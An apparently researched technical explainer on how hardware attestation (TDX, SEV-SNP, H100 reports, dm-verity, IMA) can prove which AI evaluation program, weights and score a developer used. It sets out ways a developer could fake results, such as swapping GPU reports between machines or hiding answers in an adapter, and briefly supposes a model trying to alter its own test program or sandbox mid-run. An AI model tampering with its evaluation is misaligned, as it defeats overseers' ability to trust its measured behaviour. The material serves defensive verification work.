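Even unmodified firmware can be unsuitable. A file in the source repository of QEMU, an open-source program that runs virtual machines, describes two builds of the open TDX firmware. In the general-purpose build, called Config-A, the VM still has to trust the hypervisor. If the developer owns the host, the outsider should not accept that build, even though its MRTD is a known value.

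The fourth link uses dm-verity, a Linux feature for read-only disks. It divides the disk into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. With SHA-256, 128 of these hashes fit into another block, which dm-verity hashes in turn. This continues until one hash is left, called the root hash. A 4 GiB disk has 1,048,576 data blocks, which need 8,192 hash blocks at the first level, 64 at the second and 1 at the third. The tree takes up about 32 MiB.

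Whenever the kernel reads a data block, it checks the hashes from that block up to the root and returns an error if any of them is wrong. It can cache the hash blocks, and it doesn't need to read the whole disk at startup. Both the initial disk image and the root hash have to be measured, because a modified image could mount the disk without dm-verity.

The container digest in the last link is a hash of a list that contains the hashes of the container's files and settings. A tag such as "eval:v2" is only a name, and whoever controls the container registry can point it at a different program.

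### What one changed byte does

Suppose E reads a script containing "attempts=1", and the developer changes it to "attempts=5" so that M gets five tries at each question. The script is in the third block of a four-block disk.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy version. The toy hash of a piece of text is the sum of its byte values, keeping only the last three digits. To combine two hashes, use

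F(x, y) = last three digits of (31x + 17y).

The other blocks have hashes 112, 845 and 390. The left half of the tree is F(112, 845) = 837 in both cases. The rest changes:

| Step | Original script | Changed script |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the script's block | 992 | 996 |
| Right half of the tree: F(script, 390) | 382 | 506 |
| Root hash: F(837, right half) | 441 | 549 |
| Command line | roothash=441 | roothash=549 |
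| Hash of the command line | 86 | 95 |
| RTMR2 after extension: F(0, command line) | 462 | 615 |

The outsider expects 462 and sees 615. If the developer changes the script without changing the 441 on the command line, RTMR2 is correct, but the kernel returns an error when E tries to read the script.

With the toy hash, the developer could easily make another change that brought the sum back to 992. No one knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256 or SHA-384.

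Under SEV-SNP, the changed command line would alter the launch measurement if the launch contents included its hash. Otherwise, it would alter a register in the virtual TPM.

### Where the NVIDIA driver fits

The GPU's report leaves out the kernel module nvidia.ko, but the CPU's measurement can cover it. If the image's builder installs the module on the read-only disk before calculating the root hash, editing the module will change both the root hash and the CPU's measurement. The root hash also covers the CUDA libraries and GPU firmware files on that disk.

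Linux must also be unable to load a different module from elsewhere. An image can enforce this by accepting only modules from the verified disk, or only modules signed with a key that the developer does not have. Without such a rule, the disk could contain NVIDIA's original driver while the kernel runs a modified copy from a temporary folder.

A root hash covers millions of bytes at once, so the outsider can't read the driver's version from it. They need a published recipe that produces an identical disk, or a hash from someone they trust who has inspected the disk.

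### Where the chain usually stops

Most servers need a writable disk, and E needs one to save M's answers and S. A root hash cannot cover this disk because its contents change. That is fine if the disk contains only data, but programs often read settings from writable folders too. A single line in a settings file could make Linux preload a modified CUDA library.

Many VMs also download software after they boot. For example, a startup script might install the latest version of a Python package. If the package changes, the script's bytes stay the same, so the measurement does too. The script could catch such a change by checking each download against a hash written in the script.

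Even if the VM started with the right files, an administrator who can log in can change E or S afterwards. The CPU's report doesn't list logins, so the outsider has to establish from the measured image that the VM allows no remote login, console login or other way to run commands.

Python runs programs written as text, so measuring the Python interpreter provides very little information about the evaluation. Putting E's scripts on a measured, read-only disk solves most of this problem. But if E also accepts a configuration file containing Python code, the developer can change the test without changing any measured file.

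### What Linux's integrity measurement adds

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can extend the chain to files that the VM opens after boot. Under a typical policy, the kernel hashes each program, library or module before using it, adds the hash to a log, and extends a TPM register with the log entry. IMA was designed for TPMs, so a TDX VM needs a virtual TPM or a kernel that can send the measurements to an RTMR.

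The outsider receives the log and the signed register value. They start from zero, repeat every extension in the log, and compare the result with the register. If the developer has deleted the entry for a modified library, the two values will differ. The outsider then looks up each hash in a list of acceptable files.

Measuring each file separately gives far more detail than one root hash, but it takes more work. A normal server can open thousands of files, and programs that start at the same time may open them in a different order after each boot, which changes the final register value even when the files are the same. The outsider therefore needs the whole log and an expected hash for every file, and must update those hashes whenever the software changes. The kernel also spends time hashing files when it first uses them.

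IMA's policy determines what gets into the log. A rule that covers only executed files will record Python but miss a script that Python opens as ordinary data. A broader rule can measure every file that the administrator's account reads, which makes the log much longer. Neither rule captures code that someone types into Python, because there is no file to hash. IMA also does not detect changes to a program in memory after it loads.

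By default, IMA records a bad file and lets it run. A separate mode, called appraisal, blocks files without an approved hash or signature. For a fixed evaluation, a small read-only disk is usually easier to check than an IMA log. IMA is more useful when the VM has to load files that its builder could not choose in advance.

### The CENSUS study

The security company CENSUS tried to check much of this chain on real machines with TDX and an H100, which it rented through an early-access programme on Google Cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) gives these results for the CPU side:

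| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Quoting enclave | CENSUS rebuilt it from source and got Intel's hash |
| Virtual firmware (MRTD) | CENSUS reproduced the value with Google's tool, but Google does not publish the source |
| Firmware settings (RTMR0) | CENSUS did not calculate an expected value |
| Kernel (RTMR1) | The expected and reported values matched |
| Other runtime registers | They stayed at zero |
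| TDX module (MRSEAM) | CENSUS found no official way to rebuild the module and check the hash |

CENSUS combined the kernel, initial disk image and command line into one file, a unified kernel image. The firmware started this file without a separate bootloader, so RTMR1 covered all three parts. The study lists the unused registers as "RTMR2 and RTMR2", presumably a typo for RTMR2 and RTMR3. An outsider who followed the usual convention and looked for the command line in RTMR2 would have found only zeros, even though nothing was wrong.

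Google controls the virtual firmware and provides a signed file and a tool for checking MRTD, so a customer can confirm that a VM started with Google's firmware. But the customer can't read the source code to check whether the firmware measures the kernel accurately. CENSUS describes the remaining options as accepting the firmware blindly or doing a lot of reverse engineering.

Google's control of the firmware has one advantage in the running case, because a developer who rents the machine cannot supply their own and would need Google's help, or a flaw in Google's firmware, to falsify RTMR1. If the developer owned the host, they could choose any firmware, so the outsider would have to insist on a known MRTD, preferably from a build with public source.

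The study covers the NVIDIA driver less completely. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the GPU's session keys. It recommends checking the driver with IMA, dm-verity or a similar system, but does not report using either one. Its startup script installed the drivers and libraries when the VM first booted. The matching RTMR1 value covered the kernel image, but without a root hash or similar check in that image, it did not cover a driver installed later.

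E would also have been outside the measurements. In CENSUS's procedure, the client checks the CPU and GPU and then uploads the workload over the same connection. This protects a customer who wants to send their own program to a genuine confidential machine, but an outsider who later receives the saved quote cannot tell from it what the customer uploaded.

CENSUS also concluded that Intel could derive the private key that certifies a machine's quotes and sign a false quote with a valid certificate chain, although CENSUS considers this unlikely. During testing, it found a bug related to Intel's online verification service and reported it to Intel. It therefore advises clients to compare the service's result with the original quote, including every measurement they rely on.

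## 2025 and 2026: joining GPU and CPU evidence

A TDX quote can identify the software that started in a confidential VM, and an H100's report can identify the GPU's firmware. Composite attestation is the joint checking of both. Intel offers it through Trust Authority, its online attestation service. According to Intel's June 2026 documentation, it works like this:

1. A client program collects a quote from the confidential VM and, separately, a report and certificates from the GPU's driver.
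2. The client sends both sets of evidence to Trust Authority.
3. Trust Authority verifies the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, NRAS.
4. NRAS compares the GPU evidence with NVIDIA's reference manifests and returns a signed token.
5. Trust Authority checks the certificate behind that token, copies its contents into a token of its own and signs the result.

The outsider receives one token, but it contains the work of two verifiers, and each of them examined only one device.

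In a 2026 blog post, NVIDIA instead says that NRAS checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together against a reference manifest. This may be a simplification, because NVIDIA's driver and VBIOS manifests can't contain the expected hash of a VM image that the developer built. Someone else has to supply that hash. The outsider should find out which service checked the CPU evidence and what it compared the measurements with.

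Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token if NRAS is unavailable, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. A developer's first attempt to get a token may therefore fail even if the developer did nothing wrong.

### Reading Intel's sample token

Intel's documentation includes a sample token for a TDX VM with two Blackwell GPUs. The sample is useful for practice because the GPU section looks perfect and the CPU section does not:

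| Part of the token | Claim | Value |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Overall result | true |
| GPU | Measurement result, both GPUs | success |
| GPU | Nonce, both GPUs | dfd20f0d… (32 bytes) |
| CPU | Nonce | aaaaa |
| CPU | Debug mode | false |
| CPU | RTMR0, RTMR1, RTMR2 | Three different hashes |
| CPU | RTMR3 | All zeros |
| CPU | Report data | c70f66cc… |
| CPU | Platform status | OutOfDate |

The overall result covers only the GPUs. The sample has no combined result for the CPU and GPUs, so a program that checks only the overall result would accept the token whatever the CPU section contained. Intel's example policies on the same subject also test only GPU claims, although Intel presents most of them as fragments to combine into a full policy.

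The two nonces could differ for a legitimate reason, since the outsider could issue one random number and have the client derive a separate nonce for each device by a published rule. But no sensible rule would produce "aaaaa", which is probably a placeholder. Anyone could guess it in advance, so it doesn't show that the quote is recent. If a real token contained these values, the outsider should conclude that nothing ties the two pieces of evidence to the same request.

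The GPU section includes a claim that the nonce matched, and its value is true. This means the report contained the nonce NRAS expected, but the developer's client may have chosen that nonce. Intel also describes the nonce claim itself as informational and does not recommend using it in policies. The outsider therefore has to compare the nonces with their own records.

The token also has timestamps, which show that Trust Authority issued it on 16 June 2026 and that it expired five minutes later. These times apply to the verdict, and the evidence could be older.

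An all-zero **RTMR3** means that nothing extended this register. The outsider can conclude that it contains no record of E, but another measurement could still cover E. For instance, if the VM image has E on a read-only disk, RTMR1 or RTMR2 could include the disk's root hash. To check this, the outsider would need the expected values for that image, which the token doesn't supply.

The **OutOfDate** status means that the platform lacks security updates that Intel has released. The sample dates the platform's security level to 14 May 2025, thirteen months before the token was issued, and lists six Intel security advisories. Trust Authority still issued the token because it reports the status and leaves the decision to a policy.

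The quote's signature is still valid, but the outsider has less reason to trust what the CPU signed. A flaw that let the host into the VM would expose the GPU's session keys along with everything else there. For a high-stakes evaluation, the outsider should ask the developer to update the machine and rerun it. If that is impossible, they should at least read the six advisories to see whether any flaw would let the developer alter the VM or its measurements.

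### The binding problem

The token would not show that these GPUs did the VM's work even if the developer corrected all three faults, so that the nonces came from the outsider, the registers matched a published image containing E, and the CPU was up to date.

The H100's report identifies the GPU but not the VM using it, and the TDX quote describes the VM and its platform but has no field for a GPU. According to Intel, the GPU in this workflow can be on a different server from the VM if the driver runs on the GPU's server.

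A dishonest developer could use two machines. On machine 1, the approved VM runs E with a GPU in developer-tools mode, which would fail attestation. Machine 2 has an idle H100 in full confidential mode. The developer sends Trust Authority the CPU quote from machine 1 and the GPU report from machine 2. Both are genuine and pass, but the GPU that ran M never produced a passing report.

NVIDIA's engineers have an answer to this kind of substitution. They say that fetching the report over the established SPDM session, the encrypted channel between the driver and the GPU, eliminates device spoofing. For a verifier inside the VM, the argument goes roughly like this:

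1. The kernel driver agrees on secret keys with one device, D.
2. During the key exchange, D signs the messages and supplies certificates for its signing key.
3. The verifier checks that those certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, so D is a genuine GPU.
4. The verifier sends a fresh nonce over the session and receives a signed report containing it.
5. The report matches NVIDIA's manifests, so D has the expected firmware and settings.
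6. CUDA encrypts its work with keys from the same session, so D is also the GPU that does the work.

Because NVIDIA's driver accepts any certificate chain during the key exchange, the verifier in step 3 has to check the same chain that the driver used in step 2. If it accepted a different chain, a malicious host could set up the session with its own key and then show the verifier a real GPU's certificates.

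With that condition, the argument works for a tenant who controls the VM and trusts its software, but not automatically for the outsider, who has no session keys and sees only the files that come out of the VM. Once the driver has decrypted a report, nothing in the file shows which channel it came through, so the report from machine 2 looks the same whether the verifier received it over the right session or the developer copied it from a USB stick.

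### How a remote party can inherit the check

Someone outside the VM can rely on the check inside it if the VM's measured software performs the check and the CPU signs the result. The software can put the result in the 64-byte REPORTDATA field. A GPU report is several thousand bytes long, so the software has to include a hash of the report instead of the full report.

One possible recipe starts with a random number n from the outsider. The VM's software calculates a nonce for the GPU:

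g = SHA-256("GPU" ‖ n)

It requests the GPU's report, R, with that nonce. If every check succeeds, it calculates

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(n ‖ SHA-256(R) ‖ "pass")

and asks the TDX module for a report with this value. SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes, so the hash fills the field.

Let W be the approved VM software, including the kernel, NVIDIA's driver and the program that performs the check. The outsider receives the quote and R, and can then reason as follows:

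1. The quote's signature leads to Intel's root, and the platform is up to date. A genuine TDX CPU therefore signed the measurements and REPORTDATA.
2. The measurements match those of W, so the VM started with W.
3. W's source code shows that it checks the GPU over the driver's own session and writes "pass" only if the check succeeds. It also shows that nobody can log in, replace the driver or request a quote with different report data.
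4. The outsider recalculates REPORTDATA from n and R and gets the same value. W must therefore have checked R for this request.
5. R's signature and measurements are valid, and its nonce is g. R therefore comes from a genuine GPU, D, in the expected state.
6. W's driver uses the session with D for CUDA's work. D is therefore the GPU that serves this VM.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. If the developer can log in as administrator, they can take R from machine 2, calculate the right hash and request a quote containing it. Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 would look the same to the outsider, but the conclusion in step 6 would be false. No signature scheme can fix this, because the CPU signs whatever report data the VM gives it.

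Using a hash of the TDX quote as the GPU's nonce does not help either. The GPU's signature would then cover the quote, but the H100 has no way to check whether the quote describes the VM that is using the GPU.

W must also handle changes after the check. Gu and colleagues note in their threat model that the host can swap one GPU for another. NVIDIA's driver normally discards its session keys when no program is using the GPU, and the GPU then cannot start a new session until it resets. NVIDIA therefore tells users to run a background program that keeps the driver loaded. If the session ends anyway, W should stop E or repeat the whole check, because the next session could be with a different GPU.

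### Systems that join the evidence

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a working version of this idea for a network of machines with untrusted owners. The software first attests the GPUs with NVIDIA's tools. It then puts the GPU report and details of the machine in the user data of the TDX quote, so that the quote's signature also covers them. A key broker, which controls whether the VM can unlock its disk, checks the TDX measurements and the NVIDIA report. If attestation fails, the VM stops launching and its disk stays encrypted.

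The paper describes the GPU report as embedded in the quote, but a full report would not fit in the 64-byte field, which presumably contains a hash of it. The nesting is useful mainly because the key broker also compares the boot measurements with expected values. Without that comparison, an owner could run their own software and nest any GPU's report in the quote.

The system also requires a VM's later attestation requests to come from the same IP address. This is much weaker evidence than the measurements, because several machines can share one address.

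*C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential containers, treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine. This order is also right for the outsider, because a measured VM can check a GPU and report the result, but an H100 can't check the VM.

### When the machine's owner is the adversary

Confidential computing mainly addresses the first situation below, but the outsider faces the second or third:

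| Situation | Who controls the VM | Who controls the host and can open the server | Who might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer runs private data in a public cloud | Customer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Developer evaluates M in a public cloud | Developer | Cloud provider | Developer |
| Developer evaluates M in its own data centre | Developer | Developer | Developer |

In the second situation, the developer needs the cloud provider's help to attack the hardware. The provider may have little to gain from a better score for M and a lot to lose if customers find out. That argument is weaker when the provider and the developer are the same company, as with Google in the Gemini pilot.

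In the third situation, nobody independent is present. The risk from software attacks is still limited, because TDX and SEV-SNP are built to protect the VM from a hostile hypervisor. If the CPU works as designed, a developer who controls the host cannot change MRTD or read the VM's memory.

Physical access is a bigger problem. Research published in 2025, including Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, showed that physical attacks on CPU TEEs can undermine both CPU and GPU attestation. Intel said in its 2025 security notice, also titled *TEE.fail*, that the new work does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

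NVIDIA defines the scope somewhat differently. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against basic physical attacks as a goal and excludes sophisticated ones. But the GPU's protection depends on the confidential VM, so NVIDIA can't give the whole system more physical protection than the CPU provides.

A cloud customer can reasonably accept that physical attacks are "out of scope" if their provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. The exclusion is much less reassuring when the developer owns the building, because the developer could work on one server for months and the outsider would see only the signed files at the end. A successful attack could then let the developer pass off a false evaluation as genuine, whereas a cloud customer has to worry about an attack on their own workload.

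Signed reports alone cannot establish that nobody opened the servers, so an outsider should prefer an evaluation in a data centre that neither the developer nor its close partners control. If the developer has to use its own machines, the outsider could send inspectors or seal the servers.

Denial of service is also out of scope for these systems. A host can stop any VM at any time, which is mostly a nuisance for a customer. But a developer who owns the host could stop runs that seem to be going badly, then show the outsider valid attestation evidence for a good one.

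### Evidence about where the VM ran

Ordinary attestation shows what code a confidential VM runs but not where, so the outsider could ask for evidence that the VM ran in a particular provider's data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) proposes supplying this evidence by linking the VM's measurements to evidence from a TPM on the provider's platform, which requires both to come from the same physical machine. The proposal addresses relay attacks, including one that mixes evidence from different machines, much like the substitution of GPU reports above. The paper gives a formal proof that the method works even if the host's software is malicious.

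This approach has two roots of trust, the CPU's manufacturer and the infrastructure provider. In a public cloud, the outsider gets a statement about location from a provider that is independent of the developer. That statement adds little if the developer uses its own data centre, because the developer is then the infrastructure provider.

Evidence about a VM also does not identify the other end of a network connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that attestation establishes the properties of an environment, but something else has to tie those properties to the endpoint that receives the client's data. Attested TLS tries to make that link by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarized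 research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client could verify one machine and still be connected to another.

This matters most to an evaluator who plans to send secret questions over the connection. An outsider who receives a signed quote and checks the hashes in its report data does not depend on the connection in the same way, because the signature is valid however the quote arrived.

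### What TDISP would change

On an H100, NVIDIA's driver in the VM handles the SPDM session and encrypts data for the bounce buffer. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is an industry standard that moves much of this work into the CPU's trusted layer. Intel implements it as TDX Connect and AMD as SEV-TIO.

The central component is a security manager, which on AMD is firmware in a separate processor and on Intel is software in a protected CPU mode. In outline, it would connect a GPU like this:

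1. The security manager authenticates the GPU over SPDM and obtains its measurements.
2. It installs encryption keys at both ends of the PCIe link.
3. The GPU locks its configuration, so the host cannot change it unnoticed.
4. The VM receives the GPU's evidence and decides whether to accept the device.
5. Once the VM accepts, the CPU lets the GPU read and write the VM's private memory directly.

With TDISP, the GPU would no longer need a bounce buffer, and the PCIe hardware would encrypt the traffic. Gu and colleagues argue that the current design makes it harder to decide which data needs protection, and so increases the risk that NVIDIA's software leaves some of it exposed. TDISP would reduce that risk and should also improve performance.

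The more important change for an outsider is in the binding. According to a Linux kernel commit message, the security manager sets up the link instead of an ordinary driver so that a confidential VM can later request certification of the device from it. The VM could then learn from the CPU's trusted layer which GPU is attached, and a modified NVIDIA driver could no longer create the binding just by forwarding another GPU's report.

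The outsider would still need the answer in a form they could check. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, AMD's attestation report shows whether the platform has Trusted I/O, the feature behind SEV-TIO, but that would not identify the GPU or its firmware. Measured software in the VM would still have to examine the device and put the result in the CPU report's report data, unless a future CPU report included the device's evidence. TDISP also would not measure E, M or S.

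### Which GPUs support it

NVIDIA connects TDISP with its Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, but using it also requires support from the CPU, the GPU's firmware, NVIDIA's driver, the operating system and any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described direct access on the B100 and B200 as a future alternative to bounce buffers. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list only bounce-buffer modes for both the H100 and Blackwell generations.

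The Linux work has advanced since then. Linux 6.19 added PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, according to KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026). Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, submitted the second of four planned phases for SEV-TIO:

| Phase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Encryption of the PCIe link, on the host only |
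| 2 | Locking the device and letting the VM accept it |
| 3 | Secure access between the device and private memory |
| 4 | Device attestation, with certificates and measurements |

The phase that matters most to the outsider comes last. Intel's work was at an earlier stage in March 2026, when Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed Linux support for TDX Connect that covered only link encryption. Intel previewed TDX Connect at NVIDIA's GTC conference that year.

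In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid tested B200 GPUs with TDX and a 595-series driver. Data still went through bounce buffers, and they wrote that hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet shipping on their system. Intel also lists an "Encrypted Bounce Buffer" as a feature of its processors in NVIDIA's newer DGX Rubin NVL8 systems. As of late 2026, Blackwell appears to be the first NVIDIA generation planned to support TDISP, but neither NVIDIA nor Intel appears to have announced a production release that uses it.

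None of this changes the H100. NVIDIA has described TDISP only for later GPUs, so an H100 will probably keep using bounce buffers and a session that the kernel driver controls. An outsider who wants to confirm that an H100 is attached to a particular VM will still depend on measured software inside that VM.

The work is greater if M needs several GPUs. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for Hopper, one VM receives all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. The VM's software has to check every GPU and include all eight reports in the hash:

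REPORTDATA = SHA-512(n ‖ SHA-256(R₁) ‖ … ‖ SHA-256(R₈) ‖ "pass")

It should also check the switches, because data passes through them. NVIDIA does not encrypt traffic between the GPUs in this mode, although it does on Blackwell. Parts of M's calculation therefore cross the server unencrypted, which matters most when the developer owns the server and can open it.

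## Proving which evaluation program ran: a worked example

Suppose the developer runs E on one server with Intel TDX and eight H100s, all assigned to a single confidential VM. M's weights take up 400 GB, too much for one 80 GB GPU. W is again the approved VM software. The outsider wants evidence that W gave M the questions in a file Q, used the settings in a file C, and produced the score S.

The developer can't buy this evidence as a ready-made service. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation tools of three cloud vendors, including Amazon and Google, and found that none cryptographically signs evaluation results. The paper rates signed results as needing research and development. Most of the parts exist, though, and the developer could combine them as follows.

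### Before the run

The two sides first need a fixed VM image. It contains the kernel, NVIDIA's driver and CUDA libraries, the software that runs M, E with its scoring script, and a startup program that controls the whole run. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* gives a similar list for an image that serves a model to customers, and specifies that the image contain "nothing else" and have remote and interactive login disabled. NVIDIA allows a separately approved emergency access path, but the outsider should refuse an image that has one.

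Someone other than the developer then builds the image from the published source and checks that the result is identical. According to Trask and colleagues, one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Their Gemini pilot lacked this independent check. Google publishes the source and expected values for the VM's operating system, but nobody else can reproduce an individual build because the process takes private signing keys as inputs.

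Some of the code that ran Gemini was also proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which took part in the pilot, knowingly accepted this arrangement. The same problem would arise here if a developer kept its inference code secret. W could run that code without network access and record its hash, but the outsider still could not rule out that the code recognises test questions and returns stored answers.

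Next, the outsider and the developer agree on a manifest that contains:

- the expected MRTD and runtime registers for W
- minimum versions for the CPU's trusted firmware, the NVIDIA driver and the VBIOS
- SHA-256 hashes of M's weights, Q and C

Both sides sign the manifest and publish it in an append-only log before the run. Without a log, the developer could run several configurations and then write a manifest for the one with the best score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes the same step for a funding agency that uses AI to assess applications. The agency logs the hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software when it adopts the policy, so it can't change the rules retroactively.

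If Q is secret, its author can publish its hash instead of the file. They should add a long random value to the file before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could check a guess at the questions by hashing it and comparing the result with the published hash.

### Booting and checking eight GPUs

Once the manifest is in the log, the outsider sends the developer a random number n, and the developer boots the server. The CPU records W in its measurements through the chain described earlier. The startup program reads n and derives the GPU nonce g from it.

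The eight GPUs must be in protected PCIe mode because ordinary confidential mode allows only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA supports protected PCIe only on air-cooled Hopper servers. The startup program requests twelve reports, one from each GPU and each of the four NVSwitch chips. It uses the driver's own session with each GPU to rule out substituted reports.

W also has to count the reports. Intel's sample policies for multi-GPU attestation require every GPU in the token to pass, so in Intel's example of a mixed result, one failed GPU makes the overall result false. But that check would also succeed if the token contained only seven GPUs and all seven passed. W should require eight reports with eight different identities, and confirm that the driver detects no other GPU.

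Meta already runs a check like this in production on H100s with AMD SEV-SNP. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes VMs that run AI models on users' private messages. Each VM retrieves the GPU's report as it boots and compares it with NVIDIA's expected values. The VM's software contains a fixed list of the VBIOS and NVSwitch versions that Meta uses. If any check fails, the VM shuts down. The host supplies the expected values, which is safe as long as the VM checks NVIDIA's signature on them.

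W should shut down in the same way. The outsider can then infer from any later output that the GPU checks succeeded.

### Hashing the inputs and running the test

The startup program now hashes the weights, Q and C. Hashing 400 GB of weights at 2 GB per second would take a little over three minutes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes its weights once at startup and reuses the result for every answer. That hash covers both the base model and an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour). W should cover both too, since a developer could otherwise leave the base model unchanged and put the test answers into an adapter.

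The program must use the same bytes that it hashed. If it hashed the weights from an ordinary disk and then reread them for loading, a hostile host could return different data the second time. The program can avoid this by reading each chunk once into the VM's private memory, hashing it there and sending that copy to the GPUs.

C needs to include everything that could affect the score. Schnabl and colleagues list the context length, maximum answer length, random seed and two sampling parameters for each of their tests. E would also need the system prompt, the number of attempts per question and any time limit.

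E then gives M the questions, and W records every prompt and answer in a transcript. If M can run code during the test, W has to isolate M from E. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its test program, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. TDX doesn't do this by itself, because a model that altered E in memory would not change any of the measurements.

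A long run could also crash. In protected PCIe mode, each copy engine has a limited supply of initialization vectors for its encrypted transfers, and NVIDIA warns that the application will crash if they run out. This mode doesn't support changing keys during a session, so the user has to restart the VM. W should sign a record of the interrupted run if it can, so that the developer can't quietly replace that run with a better one.

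### The digest in the CPU report

When E finishes, W hashes the transcript T and the score S. It combines these with the earlier hashes:

REPORTDATA = SHA-512("eval-1" ‖ n ‖ h_G ‖ h_M ‖ h_Q ‖ h_C ‖ h_T ‖ h_S)

This formula is an illustration, and no standard defines it. h_G is a hash of the twelve device reports, and the other five hashes are the SHA-256 hashes of the weights, questions, settings, transcript and score. The tag "eval-1" identifies the format, so that nobody can mistake the value for a digest made for another purpose.

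Each part has a fixed length. The tag is 6 bytes, and n and the six hashes are 32 bytes each, for a total of 230. If W joined raw values of varying length, two different sets of inputs could produce the same string, just as "12" followed by "3" and "1" followed by "23" both produce "123". SHA-512 reduces the 230 bytes to the 64 that fit in the report data.

The formula doesn't need a hash of E, because E is part of the image and the CPU measures it at boot. If W downloaded E after boot, the digest would have to include E's hash.

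Leaving out h_S would be a serious mistake. Schnabl and colleagues intend the signed statement to cover the result, but in their pseudocode the signed data contains only the hashes of the model and the audit, and the enclave publishes the result separately. This is probably an error in the listing, but a developer who built the system exactly as written could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

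W then requests a quote containing this value. Meta's system uses the same technique on AMD processors, where the report data contains hashes of the VM's public key and of a bundle of further evidence.

### Checking the result from outside

The developer sends the outsider the quote, the twelve device reports with their certificates, the six hashes, the score and, if Q is public, the transcript. The outsider checks them in this order:

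1. The quote's certificates lead to Intel's root, debug mode is off and the platform has current security updates.
2. MRTD and the runtime registers match the manifest.
3. The device reports pass, using the outsider's own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. Each report contains g, and the eight GPUs have different identities.
4. h_M, h_Q and h_C match the manifest.
5. The transcript and score produce h_T and h_S.
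6. n and the six hashes produce the report data in the quote.

On an AMD server, the outsider should take the firmware version from the signing key's certificate as well as from the report. An attacker who has compromised old firmware can make it report a newer version, but can't alter the certificate, because AMD signs it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's pre-launch audit of Meta's system, which found that the system trusted the version in the report alone.

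If the outsider has the transcript and the correct answers, they can grade M's answers themselves without relying on E's scoring script. If the test is secret, only the author of Q can do this.

Each claim depends on different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Whom the outsider must trust | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPUs are genuine | Eight GPU reports, which W requests and checks | NVIDIA, Intel, reviewers of W | The developer runs M on other hardware and shows reports from idle GPUs |
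| The GPUs have the expected firmware | Measurements in those reports that match NVIDIA's manifests | NVIDIA | A GPU runs firmware with a known flaw |
| The kernel driver is unmodified | CPU measurements of W, which cover the driver's file | Intel, whoever rebuilt W | An edited driver changes M's answers |
| The program is E | The same CPU measurements | Intel, whoever rebuilt W and read E's code | A different program produces S |
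| The weights are M's | h_M in the quote and the manifest | Intel, reviewers of W, and the developer, who decides which weights to call M | Another model takes the test |
| The test set is Q | h_Q in the quote and the manifest | Intel, reviewers of W, the author of Q | Someone removes the hard questions |
| The settings are C | h_C in the quote and the manifest | Intel, reviewers of W | M gets hints or extra attempts |
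| The score is S | h_T and h_S in the quote | Intel, reviewers of W and E | The developer attaches any score to a valid quote |

Intel appears in seven of the eight rows. An attacker who obtained the key that signs the quotes, for instance through a physical attack on the CPU, could therefore fake almost everything except the GPU reports. The attacker could take those from another server.

The reviewers of W matter nearly as much, because the CPU signs whatever W puts in the report data. The outsider relies on them to read the startup program and confirm that it hashes the files M and E actually use.

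### Releasing keys only to an approved image

Attestation can also decide whether a program gets to run M at all. NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models on self-hosted VMs, last updated in June 2026, covers a company whose model runs on someone else's servers. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the steps, which are roughly these:

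1. The model's owner builds and signs a VM image, encrypts the weights and writes a policy for releasing the key.
2. The operator of the server launches the image.
3. A verifier sends a nonce, and the VM returns evidence from the CPU and the GPU along with measurements of its software.
4. The verifier compares this evidence with the expected values and the policy.
5. A key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
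6. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The owner has to approve the image in advance. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies that the image's SHA-256 digest "must be registered in RVPS before production key release". The RVPS service stores expected values for the verifier. The template describes a server with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* also lists the H100 as supported, including in protected PCIe mode.

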